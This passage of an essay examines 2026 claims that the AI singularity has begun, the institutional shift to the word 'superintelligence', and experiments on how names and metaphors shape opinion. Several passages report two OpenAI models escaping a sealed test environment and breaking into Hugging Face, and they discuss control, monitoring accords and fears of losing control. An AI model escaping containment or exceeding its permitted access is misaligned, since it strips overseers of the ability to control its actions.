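On 22 July Musk wrote, "We are in the Singularity." He was replying to a post about recent advances, including news that two OpenAI models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three days later, the Relentless podcast carried Altman's remark, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026) confirms the podcast's date. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman also said, "This is the moment." Musk's post came before the podcast, although Shivam describes him as endorsing Altman's framing.

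"This is the moment" is hard to reconcile with the 2025 essay, in which the singularity "happens bit by bit". Altman still appears to mean a gradual process that people control, since he called it "hugely positive" and said he had begun to think about what to do next. A week later Musk repeated his claim because, he said, AI is "already superhuman at many things", though calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades.

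Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a different position. He said on 23 March that he believed AGI had effectively arrived, but by August he was dismissing talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* The two statements are compatible, because AGI is a level of ability and the singularity is a theory about where that ability leads. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the word "singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) says he prefers "the AI exponential", which is the more modest name because an exponential has no special date.

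### What the experts answered

Business Insider asked several researchers and writers whether Altman was right, and Shivam and The Week report their answers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that even Altman believed the claim. Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, so by his own timetable the self-improvement loop was still far from closed. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity".

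The economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and take their purposes from people. But Good's argument works equally well whether a machine designs a better one because it wants to or because a company told it to.

Nick Bostrom said that someone falling into a black hole might not know when they had crossed into it. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems don't keep learning as they work. He compared using one to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Only James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman. He thought the Hugging Face break-in showed that AI had already "slipped from our control".

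In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. That is slightly too harsh, because Musk offered a definition in January and Hassabis another in May. Neither is much use, though, because "the era that we're in" describes any period, and a point of no return can be checked only by trying to go back.

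### Self-improvement and superhuman ability

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue, in an article carried by DT Next, that today's models can't improve themselves because training fixes their internal settings. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. This is true, but Good's argument requires only a machine that designs its successor. Their stronger point is that people still start every round of improvement.

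Evidence from 2026 shows machines helping a great deal. Shivam describes an experiment at Anthropic on an open-ended research problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the starting performance and the best available in about a week, while AI agents closed 97 per cent. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic reported that its models were still much weaker at choosing their own goals.

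The gaps between Anthropic's leading models shrank at first, like the doubling times in Yudkowsky's series, but settled at about 60 days during 2026. Claude Opus 4 came 444 days after Claude 3 Opus, the next leading model came 186 days later, and the one after that took 73 days. Each gap was about two-fifths as long as the one before. If that had continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within another seven weeks. Shorter gaps also needn't mean faster progress, because a company decides for itself what counts as a new model.

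If "self-improvement" means that AI helps to build AI, the condition is met, but it is a very weak one. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that computing has used tools to make better tools since the first compilers, which translate code for a machine. If "self-improvement" means a loop that runs with little human guidance, Axios reported in August that the industry had not achieved it. In September, Chan's team still put the productivity gains below the threshold for an explosion.

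Vinge and Good both required superhuman intellect, and Good required it in every intellectual activity. Marcus applied ten tasks from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks included writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and he judged that current AI could do at most two of the ten.

Marcus wrote before OpenAI announced its mathematical results. In September the company announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds more manuscripts. Klainerman replies that even correct proofs don't show that a machine can invent a theory. He asks what score an AI system could have maximised to discover calculus.

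The claims continued into late November, when Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) collected the views of Altman, Kurzweil and others on the singularity. A week later, *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) suggested that its beginning might look like six days that month. In those days, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of another old conjecture five hours apart. Mathematicians need longer than six days to check such work. Even if all of it holds up, it would show extraordinary ability in mathematics, only one of the activities in Good's definition.

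### Prediction, control and merger

If a singularity is a time past which nobody can forecast, Altman's essay is evidence against his claim that it has begun. He predicted that 2026 would probably bring "systems that can figure out novel insights". In July 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old open problem in algebra, emerged with the help of an Anthropic model. His forecast was vague but good, and it was about a time he placed beyond the event horizon. Musk's missed dates don't show that forecasting has become impossible, since forecasters also miss in ordinary times. Forecasting may well have become harder, but to show that, someone would have to compare how well careful forecasters do now with how well they did ten years ago when predicting the same number of years ahead.

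Barrat is right that OpenAI lost some control, since the Hugging Face models carried out about 17,600 actions over several days. But OpenAI had deliberately weakened their safeguards for the test and could still shut them down. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". Marcus adds that people can still switch the technology off, and that greed is the main reason they don't.

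That last point is less reassuring than he intends. In July more than 1,100 researchers asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Technology could escape human control this way without any machine resisting, because each company waits for the others to stop. People can still regain control by reaching an agreement, so this isn't yet the permanent loss that the definition describes.

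Merger with machines is central to Kurzweil's version of the singularity. It has clearly not happened, and he doesn't expect it until about 2045. Altman also puts high-bandwidth links between brains and computers in the future, and thinks some people will choose to "plug in". But he writes that "the merge happens slowly", and in a 2017 blog post he argued that it had already begun with phones and social media. That definition is so loose that people could have merged with machines years ago without noticing.

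Musk's point of no return can't be tested at present. Bostrom's comparison explains why the crossing might feel like nothing, but an astronaut who knew the mass of a black hole and her distance from it could still calculate when she had crossed the horizon. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI, and Seth thinks people will recognise the singularity only in hindsight. Kelly, the Wired editor, admits that he used to confuse the horizon with the intelligence explosion that was supposed to lead to it. He now thinks a transition of that kind could come any day, even if the explosion hasn't happened.

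The writer Mark Pesce, whom Vinge called a "Gradualist" for expecting a long run-up, describes people in this uncertain position as "peri-singular" (Pesce, 2026). He means that people today are living, for an indefinite time, between an age when the singularity was unthinkable and one when nobody will be able to imagine anything else. This is a weaker claim than Musk's and Altman's declarations because it doesn't require anyone to know where the horizon is, though it still assumes that there is one.

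## "Superintelligence": the name that institutions took up

Musk and Altman were announcing the singularity years after one of the earliest organizations to use the word had dropped it from its name. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute held a public conference, the Singularity Summit, every year from 2006 to 2012. In January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

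### A sale and a new name

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a provider of short courses on new technology that Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had founded four years earlier. As part of the sale, the institute agreed to change its own name because the public could easily have confused the two organisations (MIRI, 2013).

It then did market research. Researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and warned that its work might change. The institute therefore wanted a name as general as "Santa Fe Institute". "MIRI" explains very little, which the announcement called "a feature, not a bug". The work was already changing, and a post for the new website, also from MIRI (2013), mentioned a shift away from "movement-building". The institute had removed the event from its name,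 but its mission had always been about the machine and was still "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society".

A commenter on the forum post *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute* wrote that the word "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations". The commenter also passed on a joke that "Volcano Lair Doom Institute" would have been cooler. The announcement itself didn't criticise the word.

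According to Timelines Wiki, the institute's reputation with donors improved under Luke Muehlhauser, who was executive director when the name changed and later wrote Open Philanthropy's explanation of "transformative AI". But the institute also changed its work and its relations with other researchers at about the same time, so it is hard to say whether the new name helped.

Singularity University kept the word and, after the last of the original Summits in 2012, held its own conferences for business audiences in many countries. It used "singularity" there mostly as a brand for new technology, which lends some support to the commenter's complaint.

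### From an event to a thing

Bostrom made a fuller case against the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that people had used "singularity" in many different senses, and that it had gathered an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings and connotations had nothing to do with his argument, so he thought he could be clearer without the word. He had worried about the same confusion in 1998, when he distinguished three meanings of the term.

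He wrote instead about superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, so a chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays.

"Superintelligence", like Good's "ultraintelligent machine", names a thing that people can build, own, sell, inspect or ban, whereas "singularity" names an event that they can predict, wait for or try to survive. A court could apply a law against causing a singularity only after the event, and would then have to work out whose research had caused it. A law against building a superintelligence would cover what a laboratory does with its computers, so officials could in principle enforce it in advance.

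The new word also implies no date or speed. A machine built after two centuries of slow progress is as much a superintelligence as one built a week after the first human-level AI. Bostrom dealt with speed separately, under "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion", so his readers could accept that superintelligence was possible and still argue about how fast it would come. An organisation that borrows only the title of his book leaves out the question of speed.

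The name may also obscure some ways the world could change. Ord's "labour explosion" needs only a huge number of AI researchers of roughly human ability. Bostrom would have counted them as a "collective superintelligence" if together they far outperformed any existing organisation, but someone who pictures one brilliant machine could easily overlook them.

"Super" is Latin for "above", so the image is little more than a higher place on a scale. But "a superintelligence" sounds like a being that might have aims of its own, and Bostrom was mainly worried about such a being. Without the article, "superintelligence" sounds like a supply of something useful, such as electricity, and companies now advertise it in that sense.

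### Personal, humanist or prohibited

In June 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. A month later, in a public letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" that would know its users well and help them reach their own goals. He said unnamed rivals instead wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on handouts. He expected people to use personal superintelligence largely through devices such as glasses, which Meta sells.

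Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, chose the name "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He meant very advanced AI that always serves people and stays within limits, and he rejected unbounded, highly autonomous systems. One of his examples was "medical superintelligence", which would diagnose illness better than doctors do. This wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because it would surpass people in only one field.

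"Personal" suggests that each user is in control, and "humanist" that the system works for everyone's benefit. The machine doesn't exist, and the adjectives don't guarantee either outcome. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be better than its owner at planning and persuasion, so the owner might not be in charge. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes a November 2026 essay in which Meta's own chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control with superintelligence" a thousand times smarter than people.

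Between the Meta and Microsoft announcements, opponents used the same word to demand a ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project. An introductory note defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

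The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The statement's website later showed 71,390 signatures.

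Having a name for superintelligence made this demand possible, because the organisers could separate it from AI tools. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says those tools could help humanity flourish. A doctor could sign and still use AI to read scans. But the signatures don't show that the word itself persuaded anyone, because nobody circulated a version with a different name.

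The companies' adjectives make no difference under the statement's definition. The statement would prohibit a "personal" superintelligence that outperformed everyone at nearly everything, but allow a "medical" one that could only diagnose.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the demand into a bill, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as a line in the sand on one type of AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Under the second part of this definition, a system that is dangerous enough counts as superintelligent even if it isn't especially clever. Sanders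 and Casar may have intended this, but it is far from what Bostrom meant by the word.

Testing for either ability is also hard before somebody has built the system. The bill therefore includes a measure that officials can check beforehand, the number of operations used in training. The bill would pause work on AI systems that take at least 10^25 operations to train until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written safety rules. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that figure in under twelve days. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. In November the House and Senate versions were both still in committee.

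### Washington renames AI

The day before Sanders introduced his bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He said that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Writing for the news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was taking over "an existing term of art".

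Trump made the change official on 29 September with an executive order. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, and says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text.

The order defines the new name inconsistently. Its opening section claims that the latest systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence", but its definition gives "Super Intelligence" exactly the meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in existing law. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (reproduced by the legal database CounselStack) defines that term as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people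 set, which would include an ordinary spam filter.

The table applies each definition to three systems.

| Whose definition | Spam filter | AI that diagnoses better than any doctor | AI that far outperforms everyone at almost everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | No | No | Yes |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft (2025) | No | Yes | Only if it stays within limits |
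| Sanders and Casar's bill (2026) | No | No | Yes |
| Trump's order (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

So far the order has mostly changed vocabulary. *What's In A Name?*, a commentary published by the law firm Arnold & Porter in November 2026, advises companies that the order changes no statute, puts no obligations on private parties and contains no penalties. It reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has begun updating its communications. It also advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings, since officials are supposed to ignore the old term.

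Trump has gone further than his order. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November, after a Fox News presenter had kept using the phrase, he wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would "soon be making that term mandatory". IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that he didn't say for whom. The reporter Billy Binion replied that Trump was now policing language, which conservatives used to criticise progressives for doing.

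The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the abilities in its opening section. If Congress adopted a narrower definition and applied it to existing laws, those laws might no longer cover simpler systems. A broader definition would bring in products that they now leave out. Only Congress can change the definition, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal.

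On the day he signed the order, Trump and six technology executives also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that build the most advanced models agree to monitor them, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's central principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The accord is voluntary, though according to its text, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

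The new term appears only in the accord's title, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so a different title would not have changed what the companies promised. A company's own use of "superintelligence" also did not predict whether it would sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Zuckerberg signed, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended without signing.

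Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. "Force" recalls the Space Force, the armed service that Trump created in 2019, but these members are senior officials with other jobs.

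### One dialogue with two names

Trump had already used the term in diplomacy. After his summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in late September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI". The White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, but China has not explicitly confirmed this, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*.

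Beijing called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own account. When reporters asked about the term, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American choice. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the two sides could "seek consensus" as the technology develops. Two days later another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred to "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. Trump's objection to "artificial" doesn't translate well, because the Chinese term for AI, *rengong zhineng*, begins with a word for things that people make or do, which hardly suggests a fake.

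The name seems not to have affected what the governments agreed. Both accounts include talks on risks and benefits, a channel for reporting incidents and another round of talks by November. American and Chinese officials had also met for talks in Geneva in May 2024, when both sides still said "AI".

The name could cause trouble in the incident channel. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough. Under the definition in Trump's order, an "SI incident" could include the failure of a spam filter, while under Bostrom's there has never been one. The two governments need to agree on a threshold even if they say "AI incident" instead.

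In November Bessent said the United States had begun the work "by establishing a new dialogue with China on SI". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that they would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, during Trump's next visit to China. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with SI. No written statement from the talks includes this. It resembles an agreement of November 2024, in which Xi and President Joe Biden said that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

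VOA, a broadcaster funded by the American government, now writes "SI (commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI)", so it still needs the old name to explain the new one. The same article shows how the two meanings of "superintelligence" can get mixed up. It reports that Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped to introduce the House bill, wants to ban it. Trump's term, under his own order, covers all AI, while Ansari's ban targets machines that surpass people in most fields or could disempower humanity. A reader who didn't know this would naturally take the two positions as opposite answers to one question.

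## What experiments show about the effect of a name

Trump's order is based on the idea that a name can change what people think of a technology, since he objected that "artificial" makes it sound fake. Researchers can test this by randomly giving people one name or another and asking everyone the same questions. If the rest of the text is identical, a difference in the answers too large to be chance must come from the name. The best-known experiments of this kind concern crime and the climate, and several newer ones concern AI.

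### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, tested whether a metaphor for crime changes what people want done about it. They first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast. Everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, while those who imagined a beast all wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. If people apply these ideas to crime, they should favour social reform after reading that crime is a virus, and police and prisons after reading that it is a beast.

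In the first experiment, 485 students read a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and the rest read that it was a "virus infecting" the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do, and 74 per cent of the "beast" readers suggested enforcement, compared with 56 per cent of the "virus" readers.

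The second experiment changed a single word in the opening sentence, and the gap among 253 Americans online was almost as large. In the third, people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. The two groups gave nearly identical answers, with 64 and 65 per cent favouring enforcement. Having the word in mind was not enough, so the metaphor seems to affect people's answers only when it describes the crime.

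The metaphor also had to come early to affect readers' choices. In the fourth experiment, readers chose one of four topics to investigate further, and 40 per cent of the "beast" readers picked the police or the prisons, against 22 per cent of the "virus" readers. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved the metaphor from the first sentence to the last, the effect disappeared. They concluded that a metaphor influences how people understand whatever they read after it. For example, the report mentions the city's weakened "defense systems", which might suggest policing to someone thinking of a beast and public health to someone thinking of a virus.

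Hardly any of the readers thought the metaphor had influenced them. In the first experiment, only 3 per cent cited the metaphor as an influence, and most of the others cited the crime statistics, which were the same for everyone. Asking people whether a name has swayed them is therefore a poor way to find out.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also compared the metaphor's effect with that of political affiliation. After they controlled for people's views of the role of the police, changing one word shifted support for enforcement by 18 to 22 percentage points, while the difference between Republicans and everyone else was about 8 points.

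### A failed replication and a reply

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found that the metaphor still had an effect when people chose from a list of policies instead of writing their own. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated that design but added a version that called crime a "problem" and versions without phrases that might support the metaphor, such as "defense systems". In two of their four experiments, they also asked for people's opinions beforehand. One experiment was in Dutch, set in the real city of Almere, with 253 participants. The other three were in English, with 259, 252 and 1,026 American participants.

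The metaphor had no effect in any of the experiments. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, the average was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Steen and his colleagues had calculated that they needed at least 967 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and only the largest experiment had that many.

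Opinions did change in the second experiment, where the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15 after people read the report, whichever word it used. Steen and his colleagues suggest that reading about crime makes people favour enforcement. But participants first ranked the policies for large American cities and then for Addison, where the report said crime was rising fast. Some of the change may therefore be a sensible response to a worse problem.

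Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one policy option, neighbourhood watch programmes combined with community outreach, had changed. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated it 59 in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted it as reform. They combined part of Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own, 876 people in all, and found that 34.0 per cent of "beast" readers chose enforcement, against 29.6 per cent of "virus" readers.

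The new classification is reasonable, but the result depends entirely on it. Under the old one, the same 876 people show the opposite pattern, with 54 per cent of "beast" readers and 61 per cent of "virus" readers choosing enforcement. "Virus" readers were much more likely to choose neighbourhood watch (32 per cent, against 20 per cent of "beast" readers). Among people who chose one of the four policies other than neighbourhood watch, 43 per cent in each group chose enforcement.

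Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a cleaner test, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. Among "beast" readers, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent of "virus" readers. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was 22 points, nearly three times as large, so the test did not replicate the earlier finding that a metaphor can matter more than party.

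The table gives the percentage of people who preferred enforcement in the main experiments. For Steen's experiment it uses each person's first choice.

| Experiment | People compared | "Beast" | "Virus" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several vivid phrases | 455 | 74 | 56 | 18 |
| 2011, one word changed | 246 | 71 | 54 | 17 |
| 2011, topic to investigate | 178 | 40 | 22 | 18 |
| 2011, same with metaphor last | 172 | 31 | 36 | −5 |
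| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment | 697 | 53 | 55 | −2 |
| 2015, combined data, new classification | 876 | 34 | 30 | 4 |
| 2015, two policies only | 521 | 61 | 53 | 8 |

The 8-point gap may also be an overestimate. A study would need about 1,300 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size, but this one had 521. Small studies tend to produce convincing results only when chance has exaggerated the gap. However, *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* did find the effect, and it made no difference whether the text used a metaphor or a simile. A small effect that appears under some conditions would fit most of these results, but nobody has identified those conditions.

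Results from experiments on other subjects are also mixed. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* reports no overall effect from describing the pandemic as a war, except among right-wing participants and users of certain news media. In the crime experiments of 2011, by contrast, Republicans seemed unaffected by the metaphor. Their answers matched it 49 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Those two experiments included only 85 Republicans, and the COVID-19 and crime studies don't support any general rule about which political side metaphors sway.

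*Exploring metaphor's communicative effects in reasoning on vaccination* reports that metaphors changed how understandable people found an argument but had no detectable effect on whether they agreed with it. "Intelligence explosion" could similarly give people a clearer idea of what Good meant without making them more likely to believe him.

### "Global warming" and "climate change"

The crime experiments added a metaphor to an ordinary name that everybody uses. "Global warming" and "climate change" are closer to the names for the singularity because they are rival labels for something that people argue about. In 2011 the psychologist Jonathon Schuldt and his colleagues reported an experiment that varied which of the two terms appeared in a survey question. According to *Who's Interested in Global Warming?*, belief was 6.3 percentage points higher with "climate change" than with "global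 warming", and the size of the gap depended on people's politics. Soutter and Mõttus later repeated the study in the United States, Britain and Australia and found no significant difference between the two wordings.

One possible reason is that people had by then heard both terms so often that they treated them as the same. If so, a rival name has most influence while it is new, and early experiments on names for the singularity would overstate the names' lasting effect. But the original gap may also have been partly due to chance.

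Even if the gap was real, it may not have been a framing effect. *Tracking Public Beliefs About Anthropogenic Climate Change* points out that some people take "global warming" to mean that every place should be getting steadily warmer, so a single place that is cooling seems to disprove it. Someone who believes this can reject "global warming" and accept "climate change" without contradiction, because they take the two questions to be about different things.

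Polls about AI have the same problem, since rival names for the singularity rarely mean exactly the same thing. A pollster can reduce the confusion by defining the term in the question, but then has to use the same definition every time. Long-running climate surveys often kept "global warming" after scientists began to prefer "climate change", because new wording would have made it hard to compare results across years.

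### Ten terms for the same software

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues studied names for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. In their first experiment, 397 people, mostly British, each answered questions about one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence". The researchers told them nothing else about the system.

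People thought of "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the alternatives, more complex than an "automated system" and more capable than a "decision support system". The choice of term accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18 per cent in how capable it seemed and 11 per cent in how complex it seemed.

But the term made no significant difference when people judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks. On a five-point scale, ratings for the other terms differed from those for "artificial intelligence" by no more than 0.14 points. The task mattered far more. People rated machines highest at predicting the weather and lowest at diagnosing mental illness, a difference of 1.8 points. Langer and his colleagues suggest that the comparison with humans may have led people to think of every system as "not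 a human". People may also have had firm opinions about the tasks already and not needed the name to form one.

The second experiment gave 622 people a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version a system assigns him to check part of a factory's machinery, and in the other it rates his phone calls with customers. The story used one of six terms for the system or replaced it with a human manager. On average, people trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence" and thought its decision was fairer. But when they answered a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just, their answers did not differ between terms.

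No term received the best ratings for every task. A "sophisticated statistical model" received the most favourable ratings of any system for judging Chris's calls and the least favourable for assigning his maintenance work. This makes it hard to rank names for the singularity by how alarming or reassuring they are, since a name that reassures people about medical research might not reassure them about weapons.

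Langer and his colleagues were partly repeating an earlier study, in which people trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign work. The result held for "computer program" and "robot", but people trusted the system significantly less than the manager when the story used any of the other four terms. The researchers concluded that the term a study uses can determine whether it appears to confirm an earlier one. But each group in their experiment had only about 44 people, so chance alone can make the difference statistically significant for one term and just short of significant for another.

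### Seven pages instead of one word

Langer's participants had little information beyond the term, but Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave most of theirs seven or eight pages to read in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of 815 who passed a reading test. The pages contained neutral articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Two versions of the articles gave the same facts. One used human terms, such as how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

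Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety tests work, and whether it is good for society. The researchers then compared how far opinions had moved in each group using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. A factor of 1 favours neither, and a factor of 10 for "no effect" means the results are ten times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does.

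When Hou and her colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of thirteen measures and was unclear on the other. For language models alone, there was weak evidence that the human wording changed opinions about whether AI would match teachers. With thirteen measures, one such weak result could easily be chance. The paper also cites two earlier studies in which human terms, or labels such as "trustworthy", made no overall difference to people's judgements of AI products.

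As a check that reading could change people's minds in a single session, a further 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, including a comparison with the power of nuclear weapons. They became more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). Their views on whether AI would replace workers barely changed. More surprisingly, it was unclear whether their views on humans losing control of AI had changed, though the articles were about catastrophic risks.

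Hou and her colleagues concluded that people may respond more to what a text contains than to how it describes AI. That fits one possible explanation for Langer's results, that a name has the most influence when people know almost nothing else. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is right, "intelligence explosion" matters more in a headline, which is all most people see, than in a long report by researchers, where the reader also learns about diminishing returns, data shortages and training times.

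All these experiments measured opinions within minutes. The effect might fade by the next day, or it might build up as people meet the same name for years. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's fourth experiment suggests one way it could build up, since "beast" readers were more likely to look for information about police and prisons, which could reinforce their first idea. Hou and her colleagues also don't rule out a gradual effect, and point out that even a small one could matter if it reaches a very large audience.

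### Names that people choose for themselves

Outside an experiment, people usually pick the name that suits what they already think. Suppose that 100 writers are alarmed about AI and 100 are not. If 80 of the alarmed writers and 20 of the others say "intelligence explosion", then 80 per cent of those who use the phrase are alarmed, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't. This 60-point gap is much larger than any in the crime experiments, even though the phrase has changed no one's opinion.

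*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the metaphors that members of the public chose for AI and treated them as evidence of perceptions that people might find hard to put into words. This method makes sense only if opinions influence the choice of metaphor. Metaphors can also influence opinions. A person who chose "thief" because they worried about copyright might become more suspicious of AI after repeating the word for a year.

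The same doubt applies to historical cases. Thibodeau and Boroditsky note that Ronald Reagan's "war on drugs" brought longer prison sentences and that the American imprisonment rate has more than quadrupled since. The metaphor may have helped build support for those sentences, but a president who already wanted harsher penalties would also have been likely to call it a war.

An imposed name avoids part of this problem. Since September 2026 American officials have had to write "Super Intelligence", so their wording no longer reveals what they think. But they all received the order at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. The phrase is also now associated with one president, so Americans who dislike it may be reacting to him.

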